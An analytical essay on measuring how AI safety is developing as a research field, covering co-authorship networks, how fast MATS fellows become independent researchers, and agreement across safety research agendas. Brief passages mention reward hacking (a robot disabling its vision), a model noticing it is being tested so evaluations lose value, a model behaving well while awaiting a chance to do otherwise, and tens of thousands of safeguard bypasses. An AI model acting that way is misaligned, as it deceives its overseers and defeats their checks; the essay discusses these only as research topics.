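The largest component's share of authors can rise even when a field isn't new. In transportation research, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) finds that this share grew from 3.4% in 1975 to 67.4% in 2025. Part of the recent rise came from machine learning collaborations that connected isolated clusters to the largest component.

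A Growing field doesn't necessarily become more connected either. Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, examined research on teams of humans and AI systems. Between 2022 and 2025, the co-authorship network built from each year's papers grew by 76%, while the share of authors in its largest component fell from 6.6% to 4.4%. Single-year networks always look fragmented, but even in the network built from all the papers from 2003 to 2025, the largest component held only 540 of 2,860 authors, or 19%. In most of the established fields that Mark Newman studied in 2001, the figure was over two-thirds.

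### Safety and ethics researchers

The largest co-authorship study of AI safety is Roytburg and Miller's, which covers safety and ethics together. Their collection has 20,690 authors, of whom 16,126 (78%) contributed only one paper. Roytburg and Miller left these people out because they made the network too sparse to analyse, and studied the other 4,564.

In that network, 83.1% of links stayed within safety or within ethics, compared with about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to community. The method itself produces some of this difference. Authors get their labels from the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels tend to match. A "pure" safety author and a "pure" ethics author could never be linked, because their joint paper would make at least one of them "mixed". Mixed authors made up 51% of the network, and the percentages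 add up only if Roytburg and Miller assigned them to one side or the other.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two communities. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the network having a few very well-connected people, so it is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

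The distances between researchers suggest a real but modest divide. Co-authorship paths of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so ethics researchers were on average no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

None of this shows whether safety researchers form a field of their own. Roytburg and Miller don't report the size of the largest component, but a lower limit can be worked out from their appendix, where 40.0% of pairs of safety researchers were connected within seven steps. Connected researchers must be in the same component, so the largest component must contain at least 40% of the researchers. If almost all the connected pairs are in one component, it must contain at least about 63% of the researchers, since 0.63² is about 0.40.

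That looks like a giant component, but the paths may run through ethics researchers, and removing them could break it up. The figure also leaves out everyone with a single paper and describes one moment rather than a trend. A yearly series from the same data would start in 2020, so it would probably show groups joining up even if they had worked together for years before then.

### Safety researchers alone

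*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, looks at AI safety separately. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belonged to one connected component of the co-authorship network. On its face, AI safety easily passes this test of whether a field has formed.

The way the students chose the papers makes this result much less impressive. They wanted the works practitioners regard as canon, so they started from landmark papers and searched for more by prominent researchers. Papers by well-connected people will tend to connect to one another. There are also about nine authors for every paper, and long author lists join groups together easily. A commenter estimated that adding papers from fellowship programmes and similar organisations would bring the total to 400–500, and the students agreed that a larger, less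 selective collection would be an important check.

The students' more interesting finding is that people with more than one affiliation hold much of the network together. They were fewer than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most had moved between universities and companies or non-profits in mid-career. They may connect AI safety researchers as postdocs connect physicists. The students conclude that AI safety is less a unified field than a "trading zone", where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power.

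Nobody appears to have published a densification exponent for AI safety's co-authorship network, or a yearly series for the network's largest component. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, which would save much of the work, but an analyst would have to add papers from before 2020.

AI safety's co-authorship network probably has a giant component. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, more than any of the nine fields had when its giant component formed. Their definition of safety is broad, but a field that large without a giant component would be unusual.

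### Why joining up doesn't show rising returns

A giant component is evidence that people in a field can work together, which cold fusion suggests they can't always do. But it may not show that the people it connects share a single field. In 2008 Bettencourt and Kaiser pointed to earlier evidence that the whole of arXiv, and all US patents, can go through a similar transition. They concluded that forming a giant component is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

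Joining also tends to happen early. Nanotechnology joined up when it had 1,460 authors, and it eventually had 333,990. Of the nine fields, only sustainability science had more than a tenth of its eventual authors when it joined up. A field that has passed this point could be anywhere on the rest of its returns curve. If co-authorship links never expire, it will also keep its giant component through the saturating phase, and even after progress stops.

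The number of links per author doesn't narrow down where a field sits on the S-curve. In nanotechnology, the curve E = cN^a, where E is the number of links and N the number of authors, fits almost perfectly over the whole period. The average it implies rises from about 2 links per author at the critical size to nearly 14 at the end, and nothing in the fitted curve marks a change from increasing to decreasing returns. If a saturating field stops attracting people, links per author will level off, but under this formula only because N has stopped growing, which a headcount would already show.

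Collaboration could raise returns by spreading useful methods, or lower them by drawing researchers into the same few projects. Finding out which would require comparing results per unit of effort before and after a field's researchers became connected through co-authorship. Neither of Bettencourt and Kaiser's studies measures results or effort.

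## Measuring how fast newcomers become independent researchers

A co-authorship network can keep growing even if the number of people who can lead research stays the same, because the new authors may all be working on projects someone else designed. A field can absorb much more effort only if some of its newcomers eventually choose their own research direction and supervise others. Newcomers should become independent in this way fastest during the accelerating phase.

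### Marks of independence

van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, describe independent researchers as people who define their own problems and choose how to approach them. They still collaborate, but no longer depend on the people who trained them. Three events leave a record of this:

- the first paper that someone leads without a former mentor as co-author
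- the first grant or team of their own
- the first time they supervise another researcher.

The first mark is the easiest to find and to fake. The European Research Council looks for at least one paper without the applicant's PhD supervisor when it awards early-career grants. Van den Besselaar and Sandström point out that supervisors who know this can leave their names off papers, and some applicants instead listed papers written with a co-supervisor.

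A grant shows that a funder trusts someone to lead, but grants may favor cautious work. The US National Academies warned that reviewers wanted to see preliminary results, which pushed new investigators to continue their postdoctoral work. Supervising others matters most for a field's growth because supervisors train the next group of researchers, but it usually comes last, so data on it arrive late.

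Van den Besselaar and Sandström propose a finer measure that combines co-authorship and topics. A researcher probably isn't independent yet if their former supervisor is still central to their co-author network, or if their papers stay within the supervisor's topics. The co-authorship part may not work where everyone's name goes on every paper, and some AI safety papers have very long author lists. Many newcomers to AI safety also have no PhD supervisor, so an analyst would have to use the mentor from their first fellowship or job instead.

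The rules for judging independence are best fixed in advance, because evaluators can be biased. According to earlier research cited by van den Besselaar and Sandström, evaluators often considered women dependent on their supervisors, but considered men independent even when they had followed their supervisors' line of research.

### Following people from the year they enter

Measuring the speed takes five steps:

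1. List everyone who entered the field in each year, including those who later left. Entry could mean a first safety paper, a first safety job or a fellowship.
2. Record when each person reached each of the three marks, if they did.
3. For each year's entrants, calculate the share who had reached a mark after one year, two years and so on. Someone who entered two years ago can't count as having failed to become independent within five.
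4. Compare different years' entrants at the same number of years after entry.
5. Link each new supervisor to the people who trained them.

Boothby, Milojević and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, followed 3.5 million US researchers, treating their first and last papers as the start and end of their careers. Between 1990 and 2010, an average of 11% of researchers published their last paper each year. For every researcher who left, 1.26 new ones arrived. If T is the share who leave each year and R the number of arrivals per departure, the yearly growth rate is

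G = T(R − 1)

which gives 0.11 × 0.26, or about 3%.

Researchers who had just started were the most likely to leave. At any time, half of all researchers had been publishing for about five years or less. A field can therefore recruit heavily for decades even though few of its recruits stay long enough to supervise anyone.

Boothby and colleagues left out everyone with a single paper because their database sometimes splits one author into several. The same rule would remove most of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection, so it would be better to keep single-paper authors and match names more carefully.

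### Contact models and the reproduction number

Newcomers mostly learn research from people who already do it, so a field's growth somewhat resembles the spread of a disease. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted a model from epidemiology on this basis. It divides a population of N people into potential recruits (P), learners (L), active researchers (A) and people who have stopped. Leaving out a term for repeated contacts, which most of their fields didn't need, the main equations are

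dL/dt = βAP/N − κL

dA/dt = κL − γA

An active researcher gets β new people started per year when nearly everyone is still a potential recruit. Learners take 1/κ years on average to publish on the topic themselves, and then remain active for 1/γ years. The reproduction number is

R0 = β/γ

R0 is the number of new researchers that one active researcher produces over a whole career in the topic when there are plenty of potential recruits. If R0 is above 1, the topic spreads. The delay 1/κ slows the spread but doesn't change R0.

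| Field | Apprenticeship, 1/κ (years) | Time active, 1/γ (years) | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The estimated apprenticeship lengths look plausible, but some of the other estimates don't. Taken literally, they imply that the average cosmic string theorist spent four years learning the subject, worked on it for seven months, and got 2.6 other people started in those seven months. Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the number of authors over time, with no record of who had taught whom. Different combinations of β, κ and γ can produce similar curves.

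An earlier study, *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005), had much better historical data. It modelled the spread of Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations about particles. One of the team had traced, person by person, how the diagrams spread from 1949. Almost every early user had dealt repeatedly with other users before adopting the diagrams, and more than 80% were graduate students or postdocs at the time.

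The estimates of R0 depended heavily on the version of the model. The average estimate for the United States was 7 with no apprenticeship stage, 23 with one, and 15 with both an apprenticeship stage and a group of sceptics. For Japan, the three averages were 17, 105 and 65. The estimates are so high because the model assumes or infers long careers, not because people passed the idea on especially often. But six years of US data is too short a record to determine how long a career lasts. The best US fits with an apprenticeship stage put it at 40 years, the longest the fitting procedure allowed.

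These models also treat everyone who publishes as able to teach. For AI safety, a more useful reproduction number is how many new independent researchers each existing independent researcher produces. Counting the new ones directly is better than inferring their number from a growth curve.

This distinction makes a large difference in university careers. *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (2013) estimates that a US engineering professor produces 7.8 PhD graduates over a career. It concludes that if the number of posts stays constant, just 12.8% of graduates can get academic positions, because only one of the 7.8 can replace the professor. Counting new professors instead of graduates therefore lowers the reproduction number from 7.8 to 1.

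*Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports that the first kind of number rose by 8.6% a year from 2006 to 2015 and then levelled off. Such a rise may mean that senior posts are scarce, not that a field is getting better at producing leaders. Discover, a science magazine, adds that many graduates don't want to be professors. Likewise, some people in AI safety would rather work on someone else's research agenda, so a low rate of independence among them isn't a failure of training.

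### What MATS has recorded

Many newcomers to AI safety train through short fellowships. One of the best documented is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks and offers many of them a longer extension.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% counting only applicants who completed every stage). It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for the winter 2026 programme.

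For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for about 120 places. MATS made offers to 126 of them (5.7%), a slightly higher share than a year earlier. It cut the most applicants, 1,187, at the second stage, using scores from language models, partly to leave a number that mentors could review. Mentors then ranked 189 of the remaining 804. Some rejected applicants may therefore have been good enough but never reached a mentor.

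An acceptance rate is also a poor measure of talent because every programme looks more selective when the same people apply to more programmes. Applying to another programme can take little time; MATS (2026) told applicants for autumn 2026 that its form takes only one or two hours.

People who know the programme also disagree about whether its fellows have improved. Measures of technical skill have risen, but some think recent fellows understand the risks from AI less well than earlier ones did. Being better at coding also doesn't necessarily bring fellows closer to choosing their own research direction.

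Alumni surveys give more information about careers, but their results depend on who answers. In 2024, 72 people responded to a MATS survey, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment research and 68% had published some. The true share of alumni doing alignment research could range from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were.

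The 78% includes 29% who described themselves as "conducting alignment research independently". "Independently" here means without an employer, which doesn't make someone an independent researcher in the sense this section measures. Someone living on a small grant may choose their own projects but have no team and nobody to supervise.

Entrants from different years need to be compared at the same number of years after entry. In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, all 10 respondents whose latest programme was in the fifth round had published since, compared with 12 of the 33 from the eighth. For funding, the figures were 9 of 10 and 7 of 33. The eighth round started in summer 2025, so its members had hardly had time to publish or win a grant.

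MATS warns that respondents to this survey were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. Its analysis is also inconsistent, since the table shows between 83% and 100% of each group at AI safety organisations, while the written summary gives 50–80% or more.

None of these figures measures independence directly. The closest is MATS's estimate that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations, which would usually give them a team. But some founders may not supervise research, and many independent researchers never start an organisation.

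Individual careers show that newcomers can become independent researchers quickly. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* profiles Nina Panickssery and Joseph Bloom. Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023 and has since mentored several groups of newcomers. Bloom was a fellow in the fifth round and now heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. But MATS chose these profiles to attract applicants, and the page doesn't give the rate at which fellows become mentors.

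### Too few supervisors

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Some interviewees thought a three-month project is too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

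This summarises impressions from organisations that MATS selected. The exceptions included some large organisations that had enough capacity to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts. Still, the shortage seems real, and it matches the number of juniors arriving. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026, three to four times the number of full-time technical researchers in McAleese's list.

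Some of these graduates have done a fellowship before. In a dataset of more than 600 fellows from nine programmes, Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that over 10% went on to another fellowship. Another fellowship may be useful extra training, or a sign that they couldn't find a job with enough supervision.

Fast growth causes a shortage of supervisors in any phase, so a shortage alone doesn't show that AI safety is in the pre-threshold phase. If a field grows by 21% a year for a decade and nobody leaves, only 15% of its members will have been there for ten years or more. Among the US researchers that Boothby and colleagues studied, the figure was about 35%.

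Within MATS, mentors don't seem to have been the main constraint. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have room for 80. The number of mentors has also grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, and about 100 for 120 by summer 2026.

Both findings could be right. Mentoring one fellow for three months, while MATS provides the money, the office and a research manager, takes much less commitment than supervising an employee for years. The shortage may therefore be of people who can supervise employees.

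### How much the conversion rate matters

Suppose a programme has 100 mentors and takes 360 fellows a year, roughly what MATS would have with three groups of 120. If 5% of fellows eventually become mentors, each year's fellows add 18 mentors, and if 20% do, they add 72.

The table below assumes that 11% of mentors leave each year, the rate Boothby and colleagues found for all US researchers, although senior people probably leave less often. It also assumes that the number of fellows grows in proportion to the number of mentors.

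| Fellows who become mentors | New mentors from each year's 360 fellows | Yearly growth in mentors, if fellows can mentor the next year | Yearly growth in mentors, if they need three more years | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 7% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 36 | 25% | 14% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 72 | 61% | 25% | 6.5 |

The number of mentors would grow by 5–7% a year at one end of this range and by 25–61% at the other. If the conversion rate were below about 3%, the number would shrink. Longer training also slows growth, especially when conversion is high. At a 20% conversion rate, three more years of training would cut the growth rate by more than half.

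Nobody has published the rate at which newcomers become independent researchers, so data from training programs can't yet show whether AI safety's shortage of mentors is permanent or will ease as recent fellows gain experience. A high rate would show that the field can increase the number of people who lead research, but it wouldn't prove that returns are rising.

### Three explanations for rising selectivity

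Acceptance rates fall whenever applications grow faster than places, which could happen in any phase. A pre-threshold field may attract interest before it has enough people to teach newcomers. An accelerating field may produce results that attract people faster than its programmes can expand. In a saturating field, mentors may run out of good projects to give newcomers, so they accept only the few applicants who can find their own.

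Data on cohorts, meaning groups of people who entered in the same year, could separate these explanations:

| Evidence | Pre-threshold, short of mentors | Accelerating, attracting talent | Saturating, short of good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until newcomers first supervise someone | Long, with little change between cohorts | Getting shorter | Getting longer |
| Share of each cohort who supervise within five years | Low | Rising | Falling |
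| Demand from mentors | Few mentors, already at their limit | More mentors each year, many of them former newcomers, who want more fellows than programmes can take | Many mentors, who want fewer fellows |
| What newcomers' first projects lead to | Few later projects, because methods keep changing | Further projects, often led by the newcomers themselves | Small variations on earlier work |

Only the row on demand from mentors has much data so far, and there MATS looks most like the accelerating column. This is weak evidence, because a mentor loses little by asking for an extra fellow whom someone else will pay. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also complicates this reading by reporting that many fellowships leave places unfilled, even though many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If mentors and places are available, the programmes must either lack applicants they consider suitable or be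 bad at finding them.

Time to independence can get shorter without any improvement in training, because a field that urgently needs supervisors may promote people before they are ready. One check is to see whether people whose supervisors were promoted early become independent as often as everyone else. If they do, the early promotions probably did no harm. The time could also get longer because AI systems are taking over junior work, which raises the standard newcomers must meet.

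The data wouldn't be hard to collect. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker with 584 entries for the fifth to ninth rounds, which records each fellow's papers and citations. Someone could add the dates when each fellow first led a paper without the original mentor, won a grant and supervised someone. If 120 fellows were all followed up, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for a conversion rate of 5% and about 7 points for a rate of 20%. A single cohort would therefore be enough to tell these two rates apart, as long as the follow-up includes people who don't answer surveys.

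## Measuring agreement on the open problems

Newcomers who are ready to lead research still have to choose a problem, which is easier when researchers in the field agree on what the open problems are. This agreement should be low in the pre-threshold phase and rise in the accelerating phase, though researchers may agree on some questions and not others.

Agreement on the list of open problems, their ranking, the standard for a solution and the methods should each be measured separately, because researchers can converge on any one of these without converging on the others. For example, two researchers may both call scalable oversight an open problem but disagree about whether it matters more than protecting models from theft. If they agree on that, one might accept a method that works on current models, while the other wants reason to think it will work on far more capable ones. Even if they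 share a standard, one may want AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, while the other may prefer to break hard tasks into parts that people can check.

### Overlap between two agendas

Agreement on the list is the easiest kind to measure, because research groups often publish agendas. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Divide both agendas into problems at about the same level of detail.
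2. Decide in advance when two problems with different names count as the same.
3. Have two people match the problems separately, and report how often they agree.
4. Divide the number of shared problems by the number of distinct problems in the two lists combined.

The result is called the Jaccard index, J. It is 0 if the lists share nothing and 1 if they are identical.

One of the best-known early lists comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who illustrate five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

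- Negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking. Rewarded for seeing no mess, it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. It has to behave well even though people can check its work only occasionally.
- Safe exploration. It should try out mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

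Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, described four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. These contain 14 narrower problems, of which three closely match problems from 2016. Reward hacking became "proxy gaming", negative side effects became "unintended consequences", and distributional shift became robustness to rare and extreme events. So

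J = 3 / (5 + 14 − 3) = 3/16, or about 0.19

This score depends largely on the first two steps. An analyst who matches only identical names gets 0. One who compares the four broad areas finds that all five of the 2016 problems fit under robustness or alignment, which gives 2/4, or 0.5.

J also can't be high when one list is much longer than the other. If the 2021 list had kept all five earlier problems, J would still have been only 5/14, or 0.36. The share of older problems that survive, here three out of five, is easier to interpret. (A generous analyst might say four. Under proxy gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building systems to verify statements that people can't check in a reasonable time, which is close to scalable oversight.)

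Long lists have the opposite problem, because they overlap by chance. Two random selections of 50 problems from a pool of 105 would share about 24, giving a J of 0.31, which is higher than the score for the two real agendas.

### Five lists from 2016 to 2026

Later lists are longer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises the views of over 100 participants at a meeting in Singapore and groups research into risk assessment, development and control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which followed a second meeting, adds a fourth group, societal resilience.

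| Problem | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Listed | "Proxy gaming" | No section; the closest is undesirable behaviour by goal-directed agents | Part of specification | Part of specification |
| Side effects | Listed | "Unintended consequences" | No section | Merged with reward hacking | Merged with reward hacking |
| Scalable oversight | Listed | No section | Subheading under evaluation | Part of control | Part of control, including AI systems that oversee other AI |
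| Safe exploration | Listed | No section | No section | No section | No section |
| Distributional shift | Listed | Rare and extreme events | No section | Part of verification | Part of verification |
| Attacks on models | Not listed | "Adversarial robustness" | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Part of robustness | "Adversarial robustness" |
| Dangerous capabilities | Not listed | "Emergent hazardous capabilities" | Part of misuse | Own section | Part of system evaluations |
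| Wider effects on society | Left out on purpose | "Systemic safety" | Economic effects and governance | Subsection of control | One of four main groups |

Most of the 2016 problems have survived in some form, often under another name. Even "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses two names for one of them, "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the main text. A keyword comparison would therefore miss much of the agreement.

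Safe exploration is the only one of the five problems without a section in any later list, though none of those lists describes it as solved. It concerns systems that learn by trying things out, and it was probably left out as attention shifted to language models, which learn much of what they know from text. A missing section can also reflect one group's choices, since reward hacking had no section in 2024 but had one again a year later.

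New problems have mostly followed changes in the technology. Anwar and colleagues argue that language models raise many problems that the earlier lists don't discuss. Bengio and colleagues included an entry on models that recognise when someone is testing them, and gave societal resilience its own group because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased. The field's scope has also widened. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that the 2021 list already took a broader view of safety than the 2016 one by including monitoring and systemic effects.

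Low overlap between lists from different years is weak evidence of a pre-threshold field. Even if researchers had agreed completely with one another in 2016 and again in 2026, their lists from the two years would still differ. Comparing agendas from the same year is fairer.

A problem could also leave the list because researchers had solved it, which would be a much better sign. The problem closest to being solved is AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented. Bengio and colleagues consider the science there comparatively mature and think the main obstacles are achieving adoption, agreeing on common standards and making safeguards hard to remove.

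High overlap needs the same caution, because the lists aren't independent. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2016 and 2021 lists and contributed to the 2025 one. Stephen Casper helped write all three later lists. All eight members of the 2025 list's planning committee joined the steering committee for its successor. Song and colleagues also drew on more than a dozen earlier agendas, including those of Anwar and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. An analyst whose own list overlaps with one of these may simply have read it.

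Agendas also tend to leave out the most contested questions. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", Hendrycks and colleagues wanted problems "ready for research", and Anwar and colleagues gave priority to problems that were "prime for research" and not speculative. These criteria are sensible for giving people something to do, but disputes about fundamentals are usually not ready for experiments, so lists chosen this way will make a field look more united than it is.

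### Agreement on the ranking

Two people with identical lists may put them in opposite orders. If several experts rank the same problems, Kendall's W measures how well their rankings agree:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of experts and n the number of problems. Each problem's total is the sum of the ranks the experts gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the experts rank the problems in the same order. If their rankings are unrelated, W averages 1/m, so a small panel can seem to agree by chance.

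Suppose three experts rank problems A, B, C and D. The first ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, the second 1, 3, 2, 4, and the third 2, 1, 3, 4. The rank totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12. The squared deviations of these totals from their mean add up to S = 35, which gives a Kendall's W of 0.78. Three unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.33 on average.

The most detailed data on priorities come from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical research into 105 areas, starting mainly from the list by Anwar and colleagues, and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied. Each chose categories that matched their expertise and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

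- Importance: solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The "promise" of an area is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, with a maximum of 25. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76.

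| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deceit, scheming, skill at persuasion and a model's awareness of its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
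| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why networks with more parameters than training examples can still work well on new data | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms favour by default | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training reduces a network's errors | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

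Tests and monitoring scored well, and the theory of why neural networks learn came last. This broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact order. If a fourth person had given the top area a 3 for importance, it would have fallen to joint fourth.

The spread of answers is at least as informative. Answers spread evenly over a five-point scale have a variance of 2. The variance, averaged over importance and tractability, was only 0.29 among the 16 people who rated detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities. It was 2.80 among the 12 who rated building verifiable and robust AI architectures, so many of their answers must have been near the two ends of the scale.

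The raters agreed that it was worth finding out whether interpretability methods work, but disagreed about the value of one of the main approaches. The variance was 0.44 for validating and applying interpretability methods, and 2.56 for feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify what parts of a network represent and how they work together.

Some of the agreement comes from the scale. If the average answer is 4.5, the variance can't be much above 1.75, because most answers must be 4 or 5. With an average of 3.5, it can reach about 3.75. This partly explains why the five areas with the most agreement were all among the 15 most promising.

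The choice of raters matters more, because people may rate their own specialities too highly. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this. Of the 53 raters, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a sign of broad optimism, but it may only show that researchers believe in what they work on.

All the areas under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability were among the 29 with too few ratings. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how AI ethics researchers, who mostly work with one another, would set priorities.

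The survey also can't show whether any two experts would put the areas in a similar order, because they rated different areas. For the same reason, W can't be calculated from their ratings. A future survey could easily fix this by asking everyone to rank the same ten areas before rating their own specialities.

### Agreement on solutions and methods

To find out whether researchers share a standard, an analyst can ask them to judge the same work. Suppose two reviewers read 50 papers and decide whether each result, if correct, would be real progress on its problem. Each says yes to half of the papers, and they give the same answer on 35. They agree 70% of the time, but chance alone would produce 50%, so Cohen's kappa is

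(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The most useful comparison is between pairs of reviewers from the same school of thought and pairs from rival schools. If agreement is 0.6 within schools and 0.1 between them, the field has several standards, as Kuhn's early sciences did. If both figures are about 0.5, researchers share a standard even if they prefer different approaches.

No one appears to have measured agreement on the open problems in AI safety, but the field's definitions suggest that researchers haven't settled on a standard for alignment. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, even if it lacks the ability to succeed. According to Song and colleagues, much current research instead uses the word to mean that a system behaves as intended. A well-meaning but incompetent system meets only the first definition, while one that behaves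 perfectly as it waits for a chance to do something else meets only the second, at least for now.

Agreement on what counts as evidence can also fall while a field is advancing. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined Claude 4.6, the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, although passing a set of behavioural tests used to look like reasonable evidence that a model was safe. Lower agreement may therefore mean that the old tests no longer work on newer models, not that researchers have split into schools.

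A simple measure of agreement on methods is the chance that two randomly chosen papers on the same problem use the same approach. This equals the sum of the squares of each approach's share of the papers. Four equally popular approaches give 0.25. If one has 70% of the papers and the other three have 10% each, the result is 0.52.

The survey's ratings for scalable oversight suggest that no method is a clear favourite yet. Debate averaged 4.10 for importance. Iterated distillation and amplification, which uses copies of a model to help train a more capable one, averaged 4.00. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, averaged 3.22, and training on feedback from an AI system averaged 3.10. Only nine or ten people rated each method, so the differences between neighbouring averages are too small to mean much.

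High agreement on methods shows that a field has a routine, but an analyst still has to check whether the routine works. For example, developers commonly defend models by training them on examples of attacks, which Bengio and colleagues call a standard but flawed defence. They cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

### Whether agreement means that a paradigm is forming

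Bengio and colleagues report a high level of expert agreement on research priorities across companies, countries and institutions. This might be a sign that a paradigm is forming, since the same problems keep coming up, people from rival companies and governments support the same document, and researchers can work on narrower questions. If so, AI safety may be leaving the stage in which schools of thought spend their energy arguing about fundamentals.

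One reason for doubt is that committees tend to produce agreement. Organisers of both Singapore meetings circulated a draft, collected comments and revised the text to reflect points of broad consensus. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* describes the 2025 meeting as an effort to "identify and demonstrate consensus". A process with that goal will usually yield a list that everyone can accept, however much they disagree about other things.

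For example, the 2025 document includes research on the risk of losing control of AI among its priorities, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is in the next several years. Some find it implausible, some find it likely, and others think the chance is modest but the stakes are high enough to justify attention. People with these views can all endorse studying the risk, but they would presumably spend very different amounts on it.

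Shared funders could have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues discuss four of their promising areas in detail, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had funded work or invited proposals in all four. Researchers may have learned to value what gets funded, but the funder may also have listened to the researchers, so this evidence is only circumstantial. It would help to compare the rankings of people who depend on the same funder with those of people who don't.

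A better test would also replace the committee with independent lists. An analyst could ask 50 researchers from different groups to write down the ten open problems they consider most important before seeing anyone else's list. Agreement among those lists would be much stronger evidence of consensus than signatures on a shared document, if the analyst matched specific problems rather than broad headings.

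Agreement on the word "alignment" may hide the deepest disagreement. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims that researchers pursue under that name:

- task reliability, which means that a system does what its users and developers want
- social judiciousness, which means that its use doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society
- takeover avoidance, which means that a very capable system doesn't pursue undesirable ends in the real world.

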